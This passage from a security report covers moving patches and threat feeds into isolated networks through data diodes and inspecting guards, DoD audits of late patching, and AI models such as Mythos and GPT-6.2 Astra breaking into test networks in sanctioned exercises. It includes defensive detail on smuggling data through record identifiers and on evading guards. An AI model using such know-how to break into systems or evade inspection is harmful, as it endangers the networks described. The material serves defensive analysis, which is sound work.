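| lidi | 2% repair data (the default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | Everything sent once | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

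At these speeds, a 1 GB patch would take about 13 seconds with the reliable lidi setting and 19 seconds with pydiode. Even with zero failures in 10,000 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.03%, or about 0.24% for a file eight times as large. That would be acceptable for patches as long as someone on the high side noticed the failure and had the file sent again.

The fiber lost almost nothing. In tests with a simpler program, 99.99% of the missing packets had reached the receiving computer, which then discarded them because the program wasn't reading fast enough. Lagadec had described this problem. Other causes accounted for the loss of only about one in every 50 million packets sent. Losses came in clusters, which probably explains why lidi needed 50% repair data when 2% would have been ample for scattered losses. Pydiode sends 100 packets and then repeats them, so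 it can recover from a burst of up to 100 lost packets.

The remedy was mostly to reorganize the receiving program. At 500 megabits per second, only 33% of transfers succeeded when one part of the program both read packets and wrote out the data. All of them succeeded when a second part handled the writing. Lagadec had limited the sending speed to suit the receiver, but Story and den Besten found that slower isn't always safer. Doubling the speed to one gigabit per second raised the single-part program's success rate to 99%.

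The receiving program runs on the protected network and handles data from a less trusted one, so any flaw in it could give an attacker a way in. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code for a security team to review, while Lidi has 3,592, plus 887,355 in the software it depends on. The choice of computer also matters. When the researchers sent data continuously between Mac minis, the machines crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours.

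It's unclear whether a commercial diode would lose fewer files, because vendors don't publish reliability data. They can, however, offer official approval. secunet's 2018 data sheet states that its diode is approved for networks up to Secret, although the evaluation didn't cover the proxies around it. In New Zealand, GCSB (2025) requires a "high assurance" diode between a Confidential network and an unclassified one. Parts bought online for $70 have no such approval, so for now their likely users are universities, companies and security teams that want to try out a diode before buying a commercial one.

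### Deciding what to send

An ordinary update server can check what is installed on each computer and send only what is missing. A staging server that sends patches through an inward diode can't check, because the diode lets no data back out. Software often has *dependencies*, other programs that it needs in particular versions, and a patch that arrives without them may fail to install or may break something that used to work.

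The simplest solution is to send everything and select the needed updates on the high side. CELAR did nearly this by copying the WSUS server's files and database across. The internal server could then communicate normally with the computers around it and work out which updates each one needed. This makes the transfer larger, but that hardly matters for patches when the diode can move a gigabyte in seconds or minutes.

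Microsoft has made the choice easier by issuing *cumulative* updates, which include all earlier fixes. Washington State University told its administrators that the emergency WSUS patch of October 2025 was cumulative and required no previous updates, so a closed network that had missed several months would have needed only one file.

The future of WSUS is uncertain. Policht (2026), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum, explains that Microsoft stopped developing it in September 2024 but should support it until at least 2035. Microsoft is steering customers toward cloud services, which a closed network can't reach. However, it postponed a plan to stop supplying hardware drivers through WSUS, citing feedback about disconnected devices as a main reason.

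A second option is to keep a record on the low side of what the high side should already have. *Synchronizing content between Satellite Servers*, a Red Hat manual for its Linux update server, describes two servers separated by an air gap. The first export contains everything, and each later one contains only what has changed since the previous one. Administrators have to set the connected server to download every package immediately. Otherwise it may have only a listing, and no file to export, for a package that no computer has requested yet.

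Such a record shows only what the low side sent, which may differ from what arrived. If an incremental export is lost, the next one doesn't include its contents, so the internal server has a gap. Suppose a site sends a 1 GB export every week and transmits each packet twice, with the random losses of the earlier example. Each export has a 0.7% chance of failing, so the chance of at least one gap in a year is about 31%. Sending each packet three times would almost eliminate the risk. Numbering the exports would also let staff on the high side spot a missing one and telephone for a replacement.

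The third option is to bring a list of installed software out by another route. Under Livermore's rules, for example, files leave the classified network by tape after a trained reviewer confirms that they contain nothing classified, and they arrive one to two hours after approval. Only users with special authorization may send files out, and the files normally have to be text. A software inventory can be a text file, but a reviewer might well hesitate to release a list that reveals which classified machines lack patches.

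### Calculating a compatible set of updates

Once the low side has an accurate list, software can calculate the smallest delivery that will work. *Updating Service-Based Software Systems in Air-Gapped Environments* (Shabelnyk, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool built to do this for the organization preparing to verify the nuclear test ban treaty. Its inspectors would take several computer systems to a remote site, with air gaps around the whole camp and between some of the systems. Updates would arrive on physical media, but the calculation would be the same for updates sent through a diode.

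In one example, the inspected country supplies a piece of laboratory equipment that needs newer software. An officer asks to update the laboratory application from version 3.8.2 to 3.9.1. The tool finds that four other components must change too, including the planning software and the application that inspectors use in the field. It collects the right versions of all five and writes them to a drive. At the camp, the system compares the plan with the installed software before changing anything, which should catch an outdated inventory.

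The calculation can be hard because each choice of version may restrict the others. With 15 components and 50 available versions of each, there are 50¹⁵, or about 3 × 10²⁵, possible combinations. Shabelnyk and colleagues express the dependencies as logical formulas and use a *solver*, a program that finds values satisfying all of them without trying every combination. One method goes through the components in turn and picks the newest version of each that fits the choices already made. The other takes longer but lists every version that could work, so an officer can choose, for example, one that has already run elsewhere without trouble. Both methods took seconds on a laptop for a problem of this size.

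For these speed tests, the researchers generated version numbers automatically and set the dependencies by hand so that a solution always existed. Dependencies in real software can be messier. The tool also accepts the developers' declared dependencies without checking them, so an undeclared one could break the system even if the calculation is correct. It needs an up-to-date inventory, which the researchers assume the organization already has. If the inventory is right, though, computing time is not an obstacle.

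### How much time a diode saves

A diode saves time mainly by removing the wait for the next scheduled transfer. It also makes the transfer faster, and the software around it can speed up the checks. The figures below are illustrative averages for a monthly Windows patch on a closed office network that has been receiving patches on a weekly disc.

| Stage | Weekly disc (days) | Diode (days) |
|---|---|---|
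| Acquire | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Check | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wait for a transfer | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Cross | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Test | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Install | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **13.7** | **9.6** |

The patch arrives about four days sooner, a saving of 30%. Antivirus signatures benefit more because they need little testing. In the earlier plant example, a diode that runs every hour would cut their average age from four days to about half a day.

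Doubling the diode's speed would make no noticeable difference to either. An organization that wanted its patches sooner would have to test them faster, for example by keeping spare computers ready on the high side, or install them in fewer stages.

Acquiring the patch can also take longer than assumed in the table. According to Red Hat's *Disconnected Satellite*, which covers an older version of its update server, the company released ready-made disc images of updates for isolated networks only about every six weeks. A patch released at a random time would have waited three weeks on average for the next disc image, however quickly the customer could move it across. Customers could avoid this wait by running their own connected server and exporting updates from it.

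Saving four days, or 30%, can shorten exposure by more than 30%. If a working attack appears a week after the patch, the average exposure window in this example falls by about 60%, from 6.7 days to 2.6. For a zero-day that attackers were already using, it falls by only 30%.

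## Threat intelligence passed through inspecting guards

Unlike a data diode, a guard inspects the content of everything that crosses it. Inspection works best when every item is short and has the same layout. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes that gateways between highly classified and less classified networks generally carry only highly structured formal messages. A list of hostile internet addresses can take that form, unlike a software patch.

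### What a threat feed contains

Security companies and government agencies publish threat intelligence as *feeds*, streams of records that security tools can load automatically. *Structured Threat Information Expression* (STIX) is a widely used format for the records, and *Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information* (TAXII) is a protocol for fetching them. Both grew out of specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security. The standards body OASIS approved version 2.1 of both on June 10, 2021 (OASIS, 2021). *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (OASIS, 2025) contains draft corrections to STIX.

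A TAXII server holds records in collections. A client requests a whole collection, or only the records added since its last request, and the server sends them. This exchange needs traffic in both directions, so it cannot cross a one-way boundary. A client on the low side can fetch the records, and a separate TAXII server on the high side can distribute them once they have crossed.

The STIX record for an indicator must include a pattern to look for. It can also include a short description and the period during which the indicator is useful, as the specification text on the programmers' site pkg.go.dev explains. This is a simplified, invented example:

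```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f7c1c52-9a0e-4d6b-8b1f-6e2a5d90c417",
  "created": "2026-11-02T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-11-02T09:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Greyfinch command server",
  "description": "Infected machines contact this server for orders.",
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.45']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
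  "valid_until": "2026-11-16T09:00:00Z"
}
```

A security tool that loads this record will look for traffic to 203.0.113.45 until November 16. Malware on a network with no path to the internet couldn't reach that address, but an attempt to contact it would reveal an infected machine. Hashes of malicious files are often more useful there, because a tool can compare them with files already on the network.

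More complicated patterns can combine several conditions or require one event to follow another. A publisher can also write patterns in a different language, such as YARA, which describes malicious files, or Snort, which describes malicious traffic. A guard needs separate software to check each language, so its owner might reasonably start with simple addresses and hashes.

### One record's passage through a guard

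The guard first *parses* the record, splitting the text into fields and values. Before parsing, it should refuse anything unusually long or deeply nested, because an attacker may be trying to crash or take over the parser. Repeated fields are another risk. If a record contains two pattern fields, some programs use the first and others the last, so the guard might check a harmless pattern while a tool on the high side loads a dangerous one.

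Next, the guard compares the fields with a *schema*, a list of the fields that may appear and the kind of value each may hold. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends checking all content this way, and blocking everything that the rules don't explicitly allow. Limits on length and characters then make it harder to smuggle a command into a field that should hold a name or a date. An owner who wanted only internet addresses might choose rules like these:

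| Field | What the guard accepts | What it writes in the new record |
|---|---|---|
| `type`, `spec_version`, `pattern_type` | Exactly the values in the example | The same fixed text |
| `id` | The standard prefix and 32 hexadecimal digits | A new identifier derived from the old one |
| `created`, `modified` | Real dates, not in the future | The same dates in a standard layout |
| `name` | Up to 80 letters, digits and spaces | The same characters |
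| `description` | Up to 1,000 characters | Nothing |
| `pattern` | A match on one address, with four numbers from 0 to 255 | A new pattern containing those four numbers |
| `valid_from`, `valid_until` | Real dates no more than 90 days apart | The same dates in a standard layout |
| Anything else | Nothing, so the record fails | No record |

The guard then throws away the original text and writes a new record from the values it has checked. For the pattern, it keeps only the numbers 203, 0, 113 and 45 and puts them into a template. Odd spacing, invisible characters and duplicate fields disappear because the guard never copies them. The new record has the same meaning as the old one but different bytes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers this kind of transformation more effective than trying to detect malware. After a last check against the schema, the guard releases the record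 to the high side.

Records that fail inspection usually go to a person for review. Smooks (2021), an open-source data-processing project, describes a similar filter for military images that unpacks, verifies and repacks each file, and sets bad data aside for someone to examine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises against giving low-side users security-related feedback on failed transfers, because an attacker could use it to work out the guard's rules. An honest publisher may therefore never learn that its records are failing.

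Rebuilding doesn't remove everything an attacker could hide. A STIX identifier normally contains 122 random bits, and someone who controlled the feed could choose those bits to send instructions to malware already on the high side. At 10,000 records a day, the identifiers alone could carry

122 × 10,000 / 8 = 152,500 bytes

or about 150 kilobytes. Giving each record a new identifier prevents this. But publishers use the old identifier when they correct or withdraw a record, so the guard must always turn the same old identifier into the same new one. It can do so by computing a hash of the old identifier together with a secret key.

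The guard also cannot verify that an indicator is correct. A correctly formatted record could contain the hash of a legitimate Windows file, and security tools that loaded it might quarantine that file on every machine. The owner can reduce this risk by keeping a list of files and addresses that no outside feed may block.

### Why programs resist filtering

A software vendor's digital signature covers the exact bytes of a patch. If a guard took the patch apart and rebuilt it, the signature would no longer match, even if the rebuilt patch behaved the same way, and the computers on the high side would normally reject it.

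The guard could sign the new version with its own key, if the owner set those computers to accept that key. That would solve the signature problem, but the guard would still have no schema for a safe program. It can check that an IP address consists of four numbers between 0 and 255, but no such rule separates a program that repairs a flaw from one that introduces a flaw. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, apart from trivial cases, no general method can decide whether any given program has a particular behavior. Software can still recognize many malicious programs, but it can't guarantee that every program it lets through is safe.

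The owner therefore admits a patch because they trust the vendor who signed it, and uses malware scans and test runs as extra protection. OPSWAT, which sells file-scanning products, describes installers, disk images, containers and firmware as difficult or impossible to inspect with traditional tools. It says many organizations first bring these files into a tightly controlled, isolated area. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists *detonation chambers* as a common component of cross-domain solutions. A detonation chamber is an isolated machine that opens or runs a suspicious file to see what it does. It can miss a program that waits a few hours before causing harm.

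Full sets of antivirus signatures have the same problem as patches. Vendors usually pack and sign them in their own formats, and a guard that altered a set would break its digital signature. A site could pass the hashes of malicious files through its guard as STIX records and load those immediately, while the full set went through slower checks. The hashes would help only against exact copies of known files, so an attacker could evade them by changing a single byte.

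The guard needs patches and new signatures too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants administrators to install them as soon as possible and, where they can, to get them from the most trusted network that has them.

### What national guidance asks for

Australian guidance addresses manual transfers and guards together. Control ISM-0657 in the country's Information Security Manual requires staff to scan data for malicious and active content when they import it manually. Under ISM-1778, data that fails must stay in quarantine until someone has reviewed it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre goes further for guards and wants the system to extract files from inside archives or other documents and process each one separately. It also wants encrypted data to be decrypted for inspection.

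The agency warns that confidence in a filter falls as the data becomes more complex, which is a reason to restrict the file types that may cross. Whoever builds the filter has to show that it works. The Australian Signals Directorate's *High assurance guidance* (2026) calls for regular, independent, evidence-based assessments and a trusted supply chain.

New Zealand puts more weight on the structure of the gateway, with separate upward and downward paths. GCSB also recommends monitoring how much data passes through each diode, because a sudden change may signal an attack. This suits a threat feed, since its daily volume is fairly predictable. Monthly patches make the total jump each time they arrive, so an owner who sends both would benefit from counting feed and patch data separately.

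The UK's approach to importing data became known as "transform and verify". Software first converts a complicated file into a simpler one, and a separate component then checks the result. The separation matters because programs that handle complicated files are themselves complicated and likely to have flaws. Everfox, a vendor of such systems, points out that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the checker to take control of it. If an attacker targets the converter instead, its output still has to pass a much simpler check.

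Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a commercial version in which software transforms the data and a field-programmable gate array, a configurable chip, verifies it. According to Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, the software also removes active content, meaning anything in a document that can run. Removing it is useful for an intelligence report but rules out sending a patch, which is almost entirely active content.

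The NCSC announced new cross-domain guidance on April 21, 2026. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the agency is phasing out its original import and export patterns and will gradually replace them. The agency now describes a pipeline, a series of steps that build confidence in data as it moves. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) likewise treats cross-domain security as more than a single appliance between two networks. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's summary from May, says that the guidance contains six new design principles and that the NCSC had promised template patterns for secure transfers. Transforming a threat feed and then verifying it still fits the new approach well, since those can be two steps in a pipeline.

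In the United States, guards that protect classified information fall under Raise the Bar, a program run by the National Security Agency (NSA). According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the program covers the design, development, assessment and use of these guards, including products sold for export. The detailed standards are on Intelink, the US intelligence community's network, so outsiders can't compare them line by line with the Australian or British guidance.

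Vendors have described some of the requirements. Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* says that traffic to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet, must pass through a one-way link enforced by hardware. *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, also from Owl, says the program has led to more complex designs. Owl predicted effects on cost, performance and operating procedures, and expected some vendors to leave the market. It sells products that meet the requirements, so it would gain if competitors left, but stricter testing would plausibly have these effects.

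China's state secrets law, as revised in 2024, bans exchanging information between classified systems and the internet unless the organization follows national secrecy rules and standards. The ban presumably covers virus definitions. The detailed technical standards generally circulate only among organizations that work with classified information.

### Delay and lost detail

A computer should be able to check a simple record of a few hundred characters in a fraction of a second. Delays arise when records have to wait for a person. Suppose a feed supplies 10,000 indicators a day and 2% of them fail the automatic checks. At three minutes each, those 200 records take ten hours to review. One person working eight hours a day can clear only 160, so the backlog grows by 40 a day. After 30 days it contains 1,200 records, and a new one waits seven and a half working days, by which time many of the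 addresses would be useless.

The owner can avoid the queue by deleting the fields that cause trouble, usually free text, as the rules in the table do with `description`. But when a tool later raises an alert about 203.0.113.45, the analyst on the high side can't see what infected machines do with that server. STIX can also link an indicator to separate records about the malware and the group behind it. A guard that accepts only indicators drops those records too, so the analyst may not know whether the alert concerns a common criminal or a foreign intelligence service.

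A compromise is to reduce the most useful context to standard labels. STIX indicators can include *kill chain phases*, which label the stages of an attack, such as delivering the malware or taking control of a machine. A guard can check a label against a fixed list as easily as it checks an address. The analyst gets less than a full description but enough to decide which alerts to look at first.

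Getting a new kind of traffic approved can take far longer than inspecting it. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Pentagon briefing, recommends buying a guard that already has government approval and giving it new rules or schemas where necessary, which is usually the fastest option. Changes to the guard itself require testing in a certified laboratory, and developing a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. In *X-ARBITOR*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) mentions "months" of laboratory assessment for one of its transfer systems.

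Waiting for new guard rules to be approved can interrupt a feed that has worked for years. STIX 2.1 made `spec_version` and `pattern_type` mandatory in every indicator, which 2.0 did not. A guard with strict rules for 2.0 would therefore reject every record once the supplier switched to 2.1. If new rules took three months to approve, the high side would get nothing from that feed in the meantime unless someone on the low side converted the records back to 2.0. Planning the conversion before the switch would be much less disruptive than waiting.

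It's hard to say how long inspection takes on real networks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and GCSB describe the checks but don't give typical times, and Adam gives no typical time for approving a new set of rules. There is also no good public measure of how many useful indicators guards reject or how much context they remove.

### Indicators from secret sources

Intelligence agencies also hold unpublished indicators, perhaps because they broke into an attacker's server or intercepted the attacker's messages. Defenders on the agency's own classified network can use these immediately, but the information has to move down to a less classified network before a power company can use it, and releasing it may expose the source. An attacker who finds a new server on a public blocklist will probably abandon it, and if only three people knew the address, the attacker may also work out how the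 agency learned it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre defines *sanitization* as removing or changing content so that people without a high security clearance can see it. In the example record, an agency would probably delete the description and replace the original dates, because a creation date two days before the first attack would reveal that someone had known about the server in advance. The record might then contain only the address and a new expiry date, so power companies would know what to block but have little idea why.

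In New Zealand, only people designated as trusted sources may authorize data to leave a classified network, and the agency must log everything that leaves. When the data is highly formatted text, GCSB also requires automatic checks of its classification markings, data types and ranges of values, and an audit of the logs at least once a month. Less structured text is riskier because it can contain hidden data, and because facts that are harmless separately may be sensitive together. The second risk could also apply to a list of indicators, since 500 addresses could show which groups the agency is watching even if a single address reveals little.

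A guard can confirm that a record has an "unclassified" label, but a person has to decide whether the label is right. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the data gets longer or arrives more often. It makes sense to let software look for hidden data and leave people to judge whether the visible facts could expose a source.

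The United States has tried to use secret indicators without declassifying them. In a 2011 Pentagon pilot, the NSA gave classified signatures to internet providers authorized to hold them, and the providers filtered traffic for a group of defense contractors, who didn't have to receive the signatures themselves. A Carnegie Mellon University review of the pilot, reported by The Washington Post in January 2012, found that only two of 52 cases of malicious activity were detected using NSA data that the companies didn't already have.

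That is about 4%, a disappointing result for such an elaborate arrangement. But large defense contractors are frequent targets of foreign spies and had unusually good threat intelligence of their own. A water utility would probably have recognized far fewer of the 52 cases on its own.

The Department of Homeland Security later ran the program as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services and opened it to all critical infrastructure in 2013. By May 2014 it had 40 participating organizations. That year, the department's inspector general reported that limited outreach and resources had slowed the program's growth, and that relying on manual review had made the quality of the indicators inconsistent.

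The pilot's result also suggests that private companies already know many of the indicators that agencies keep secret. Before starting a long declassification review, an agency could check whether a commercial feed already lists the indicator. If it does, the agency can point defenders to the commercial record, which contains no information about the secret source. The agency would still need to choose carefully which records to recommend, because an attacker could learn something from the selection.

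## Late patching on classified US military networks

The DoD Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities* (2018) is the most detailed public account of how promptly administrators fix known flaws on some of the US military's classified networks. It covers networks that hold technical information about missile defense, such as engineering drawings, algorithms and source code. Congress ordered the audit after the director of the Missile Defense Agency told a House subcommittee in April 2016 he was concerned about threats to these systems. The auditors examined only classified networks because the department didn't manage the information on unclassified ones.

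### What the scans found

A vulnerability scanner checks the machines on a network for known flaws. The auditors visited five of the 104 sites that managed missile-defense information and compared earlier and later scans from each, using results from January to June 2018. A flaw that appeared in both scans had probably remained unfixed in between.

Administrators at three of the five sites had not consistently fixed the flaws that their scanners reported. The auditors described three critical flaws, meaning that exploiting them would probably give an attacker privileged access to servers. Experts had first identified these flaws in 1990, 2013 and 2016, and all three were still unfixed in April 2018. A military alert required units to fix a fourth flaw or file a plan for it by June 6, 2017, but the site had done neither when the auditors checked in July 2018.

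Organizations in the department may set their own deadlines for fixing flaws. One deputy chief information officer told the auditors that his organization allowed 7 days for critical flaws and 30 days for high-severity ones.

A site that can't fix a flaw in time can list it in a *plan of action and milestones* with a target date for the fix. One of the two sites that passed had done this for its medium- and low-severity flaws, with a target of July 30, 2019, about 13 months after the scan. The auditors accepted that the site had managed the risk, so a dated plan could substitute for a patch, as it can under the electricity standard. The three sites that failed could not explain why they had left flaws out of their plans, and one had left out all of them.

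A server installed in 2015 can have a flaw that experts have known about since 1990, so a flaw's age isn't necessarily the time a site took to fix it. The scans show only that flaws remained unfixed for weeks or months after the site's own scanner had reported them. The 2017 alert gives a firmer figure of at least 390 days past the deadline.

The Pentagon blacked out the names of the sites and the number of flaws at each, so outsiders can't tell whether a failing network had a few old flaws or thousands. The auditors also didn't choose the five sites at random, so their result can't be used to estimate the failure rate across all 104. Even with a random sample, three failures out of five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true rate, which is too wide to be much use.

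### Whether isolation caused the delay

The DoD Inspector General blamed the delay on officials who had not consistently verified that their security measures worked. There is no mention of difficulty getting patches across the boundary in the published findings on these flaws, although someone may have raised it in a passage that the Pentagon removed. The auditors had no similar networks without isolation for comparison, so they could not show whether isolation caused the delay.

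A rough calculation also suggests that the boundary played a small part. Even if a disc of patches went into the network only once a month, which would be slow, a patch would wait at most 31 days for the next disc. That is 8% of the 390 days by which the site missed the 2017 deadline. The flaw from 1990 may not have needed a disc, because weaknesses that old are often insecure settings or obsolete services, which an administrator can change or switch off without bringing in any files.

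The boundary may also have made the scans less accurate. A scanner can report only the flaws on its list, and on an isolated network, updates to that list also have to cross the boundary. If the list was a month old, the scan would have missed the newest flaws and made the network look better maintained than it was.

Some evidence comes from networks that were not classified. In March 2018, the DoD Inspector General's *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* (2018) covered seven contractor facilities with both classified and unclassified missile-defense information, and the auditors again found systemic weaknesses in how staff dealt with known flaws. A 2019 audit looked at companies that kept unclassified military information on their own networks. The Inspector General selected 26 of 12,075 contractors, again not at random, and assessed nine of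 them, plus one from the earlier audit. Williams (2019) reported in the trade publication FCW that contractors were failing to identify and fix vulnerabilities on these networks too.

Late patching is therefore common on networks without a classified boundary, but these audits can't show whether it is as bad there as on classified networks. A better test would compare how long the same patches took to reach the classified and unclassified networks of a single office. If the two networks had similar machines and staff, the difference would be a fair estimate of the delay the boundary adds. The Pentagon probably has the scan records to make this comparison, but none appears to be public.

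### Unclear responsibility and deferred maintenance

Later audits give clearer reasons for the delays. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Security Controls* (2020), itself marked Secret, examined the Global Command and Control System–Joint, which commanders use to plan and manage operations around the world. Staff at the seven sites had not consistently carried out eight of the 17 security measures reviewed, including managing known flaws. Site commanders had not appointed the required cybersecurity officials, and the cybersecurity staff at all seven sites thought the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) was responsible.

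A late patch could go unnoticed at such a site. A faster link across the boundary would deliver patches sooner, but they would sit on the update server until someone was assigned to install them.

In some cases, staff left flaws unfixed even after the military's own red teams had found them. Red teams attack a network with its owner's permission and report how they got in. A follow-up audit in March 2020 checked whether units had fixed the flaws that red teams reported, and the DoD Inspector General still lists four of the audit's recommendations as open. One is for US Southern Command to rank its unfixed flaws by risk, deal with the worst immediately and put any it can't fix into an approved plan.

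Broader reviews give the same explanation. The DoD Inspector General's *Summary of Reports Issued Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity* covers 44 reports from the year to June 2020 and attributes most of the risks to officials who had not written or had not carried out the necessary policies. According to the Inspector General's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity*, 330 cybersecurity recommendations were still open in September 2019, the oldest from 2011.

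The most recent review is the DoW Inspector General's *Lessons Learned from DoW OIG Reports on Cyber Vulnerability and Patch Management*, published on June 29, 2026. (DoW stands for Department of War, a secondary name that the Defense Department adopted in 2025.) It draws on 12 reports, issued between March 2019 and May 2026, that made 41 recommendations about finding and patching flaws. The department had completed 35 of them by June. But it operates more than 15,000 networks and cloud systems, and the same weaknesses kept turning up in different parts of the department, so correcting one command's procedures evidently did little for the others.

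The inspector general traces patch backlogs to missed testing, deferred approvals and uneven deployment. All three can happen on a connected network as easily as on an isolated one. At least three of the 12 reports dealt with classified systems or devices, but the summary doesn't compare their patching delays with delays on other systems.

One of its examples involves phones that have no air gap and can download a new version of an app in minutes. DISA had offered staff messaging and social media apps with known flaws, including one that could let an attacker run malicious code on Android phones. That flaw became public in August 2020, about two and a half years before the inspector general's February 2023 advisory on mobile apps.

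Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who runs DISA and the Pentagon's cyber defense command, has since given a similar diagnosis. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that he told a conference on September 10, 2026, that the military had put off work on its networks for three decades and had not maintained them as it maintains weapons. He said operators could no longer defer patches or new versions of operating systems.

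Stanton was speaking about Pentagon networks in general and didn't distinguish neglect from justified caution. He gave a reason for caution when discussing AI agents that change network settings. An agent could make a change he didn't understand and cut off the radio of a soldier in combat. A faulty patch could do the same, so some testing has to remain even if the military ends the neglect. He suggested using *digital twins*, simulated copies of a network, to predict the effects of changes.

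### Mythos on classified systems

Two accounts of a test on classified systems became public in June 2026. In the test, US intelligence agencies used Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, to look for flaws in those systems. Anthropic tightly limits access to Mythos because of its hacking ability. At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this claim to the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, Gen. Joshua Rudd.

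An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a more cautious account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

To break in, an attacker must find a flaw, reach the flawed program, write an attack that works against it and get past any other defenses on the machine. The two accounts could both be true, since Mythos could have found the flaws in hours and exploited them later. Both are weak evidence, because Warner mentioned the test briefly and secondhand, while the official was anonymous and may have wanted to play down the result. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*,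 points out that this was an exercise and that nobody has claimed an outside intrusion. The more cautious account, though still alarming, is the safer one to rely on.

Neither account reveals whether the flaws were already publicly known. If they were, the test mainly exposed late patching, much as the 2018 scans had, but if they were new, no patch existed and the administrators weren't at fault. It's also unclear whether Mythos started inside the networks. Agencies testing their own systems often give the tester access, and if that happened here, the result is little evidence of how hard it would be to get in from outside.

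Classified networks use much of the same commercial software as other networks, so flaws that AI finds elsewhere can affect them too. The DoW Inspector General describes a model, evidently Mythos, that found more than 10,000 serious flaws and created attacks on every major operating system and web browser. As vendors fix these flaws, administrators of classified networks will have many more patches to bring in, test and install.

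### How much delay is tolerable

A patch reveals that a flaw exists, and attackers can often locate it by comparing the old program with the new one. This used to take skilled people days or weeks, so an administrator who installed the patch quickly enough could avoid any exposure. AI can help attackers compare the programs and write the attack faster. The inspector general's June summary warns that attackers can now target a known weakness within hours. It gives no measurements to support this, but the claim is plausible given what AI models can now do.

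Suppose the 7-day and 30-day limits from the 2018 audit run from the day a patch comes out, and staff install every patch on the last permitted day. The exposure window is then the limit minus the time attackers need.

| Time until a working attack exists | Exposure with a 7-day limit (days) | Exposure with a 30-day limit (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 0 | 2 |
| 7 days | 0 | 23 |
| 1 day | 6 | 29 |
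| 6 hours | 6.75 | 29.75 |

The 30-day limit made sense when attackers needed about a month. If they need six hours, a site can meet the limit and still be exposed for almost all of the 30 days.

More flaws make this worse. If ten high-severity patches a month apply to a network and each leaves it exposed for two days, the average number of exposed flaws at any moment is

10 × 2 / 30 ≈ 0.7

With attacks ready in six hours, the number of flaws exposed at any moment rises to 10 × 29.75 / 30, or about 10. Stanton said the number of zero-days had grown tenfold. If the number of patches also grew tenfold, about 99 flaws would be exposed at any moment, roughly 150 times as many as at the start. This is only an illustration, because attackers won't use every flaw and installing ten times as many patches would probably take longer. But the effects of faster attacks and more patches multiply, so a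 site that kept to its old schedule would fall far behind.

Stanton also said that attackers can use AI to chain several flaws that seem insignificant on their own. For example, one flaw might reveal a username, a second might let the attacker log in with few privileges, and a third might turn those into full control. The 2018 auditors were satisfied with the site that gave itself until July 2019 to fix its medium and low-severity flaws, but an attacker who could combine those flaws might do as much damage as with a single critical one.

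The delay in crossing the boundary also matters more when attacks are faster. Suppose a well-run site installs patches after seven days, including an average wait of 3.5 days for the weekly disc. When attackers needed four weeks, that wait did no harm. If they need six hours, replacing the disc with a near-instant link cuts the exposure from 6.75 days to 3.25, or by about half. For a site that takes 390 days, the same link would cut the exposure by less than 1%. An office with a backlog like those in the 2018 audit should clear it before spending money on a faster route.

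Attackers have to get into a classified network before they can exploit anything on it, so it can tolerate a longer patching delay than a public web server. How much longer depends on how well its owner controls access. In 2018, the DoD Inspector General found 34 users of one network who were still logging in with only a password well after a 14-day grace period, some for up to seven years. At one building, a door sensor had been having problems for about four years, and security footage showed an unauthorized visitor pulling the door open. Some sites also could not monitor how much data staff copied to removable media. Intruders and disloyal employees can attack without an outside network connection, so weaknesses like these shorten the delay the network can tolerate.

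### Attacks on flaws that have no patch

Faster patching can't help against a zero-day until the vendor releases a fix. If attackers discover the flaw 60 days before the release, a site is exposed for those 60 days even if it installs the patch immediately.

A recent British experiment shows how an AI model can break into a network even when the network's builders know of no way in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest test so far. Earlier test networks had contained a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with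 the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke in.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
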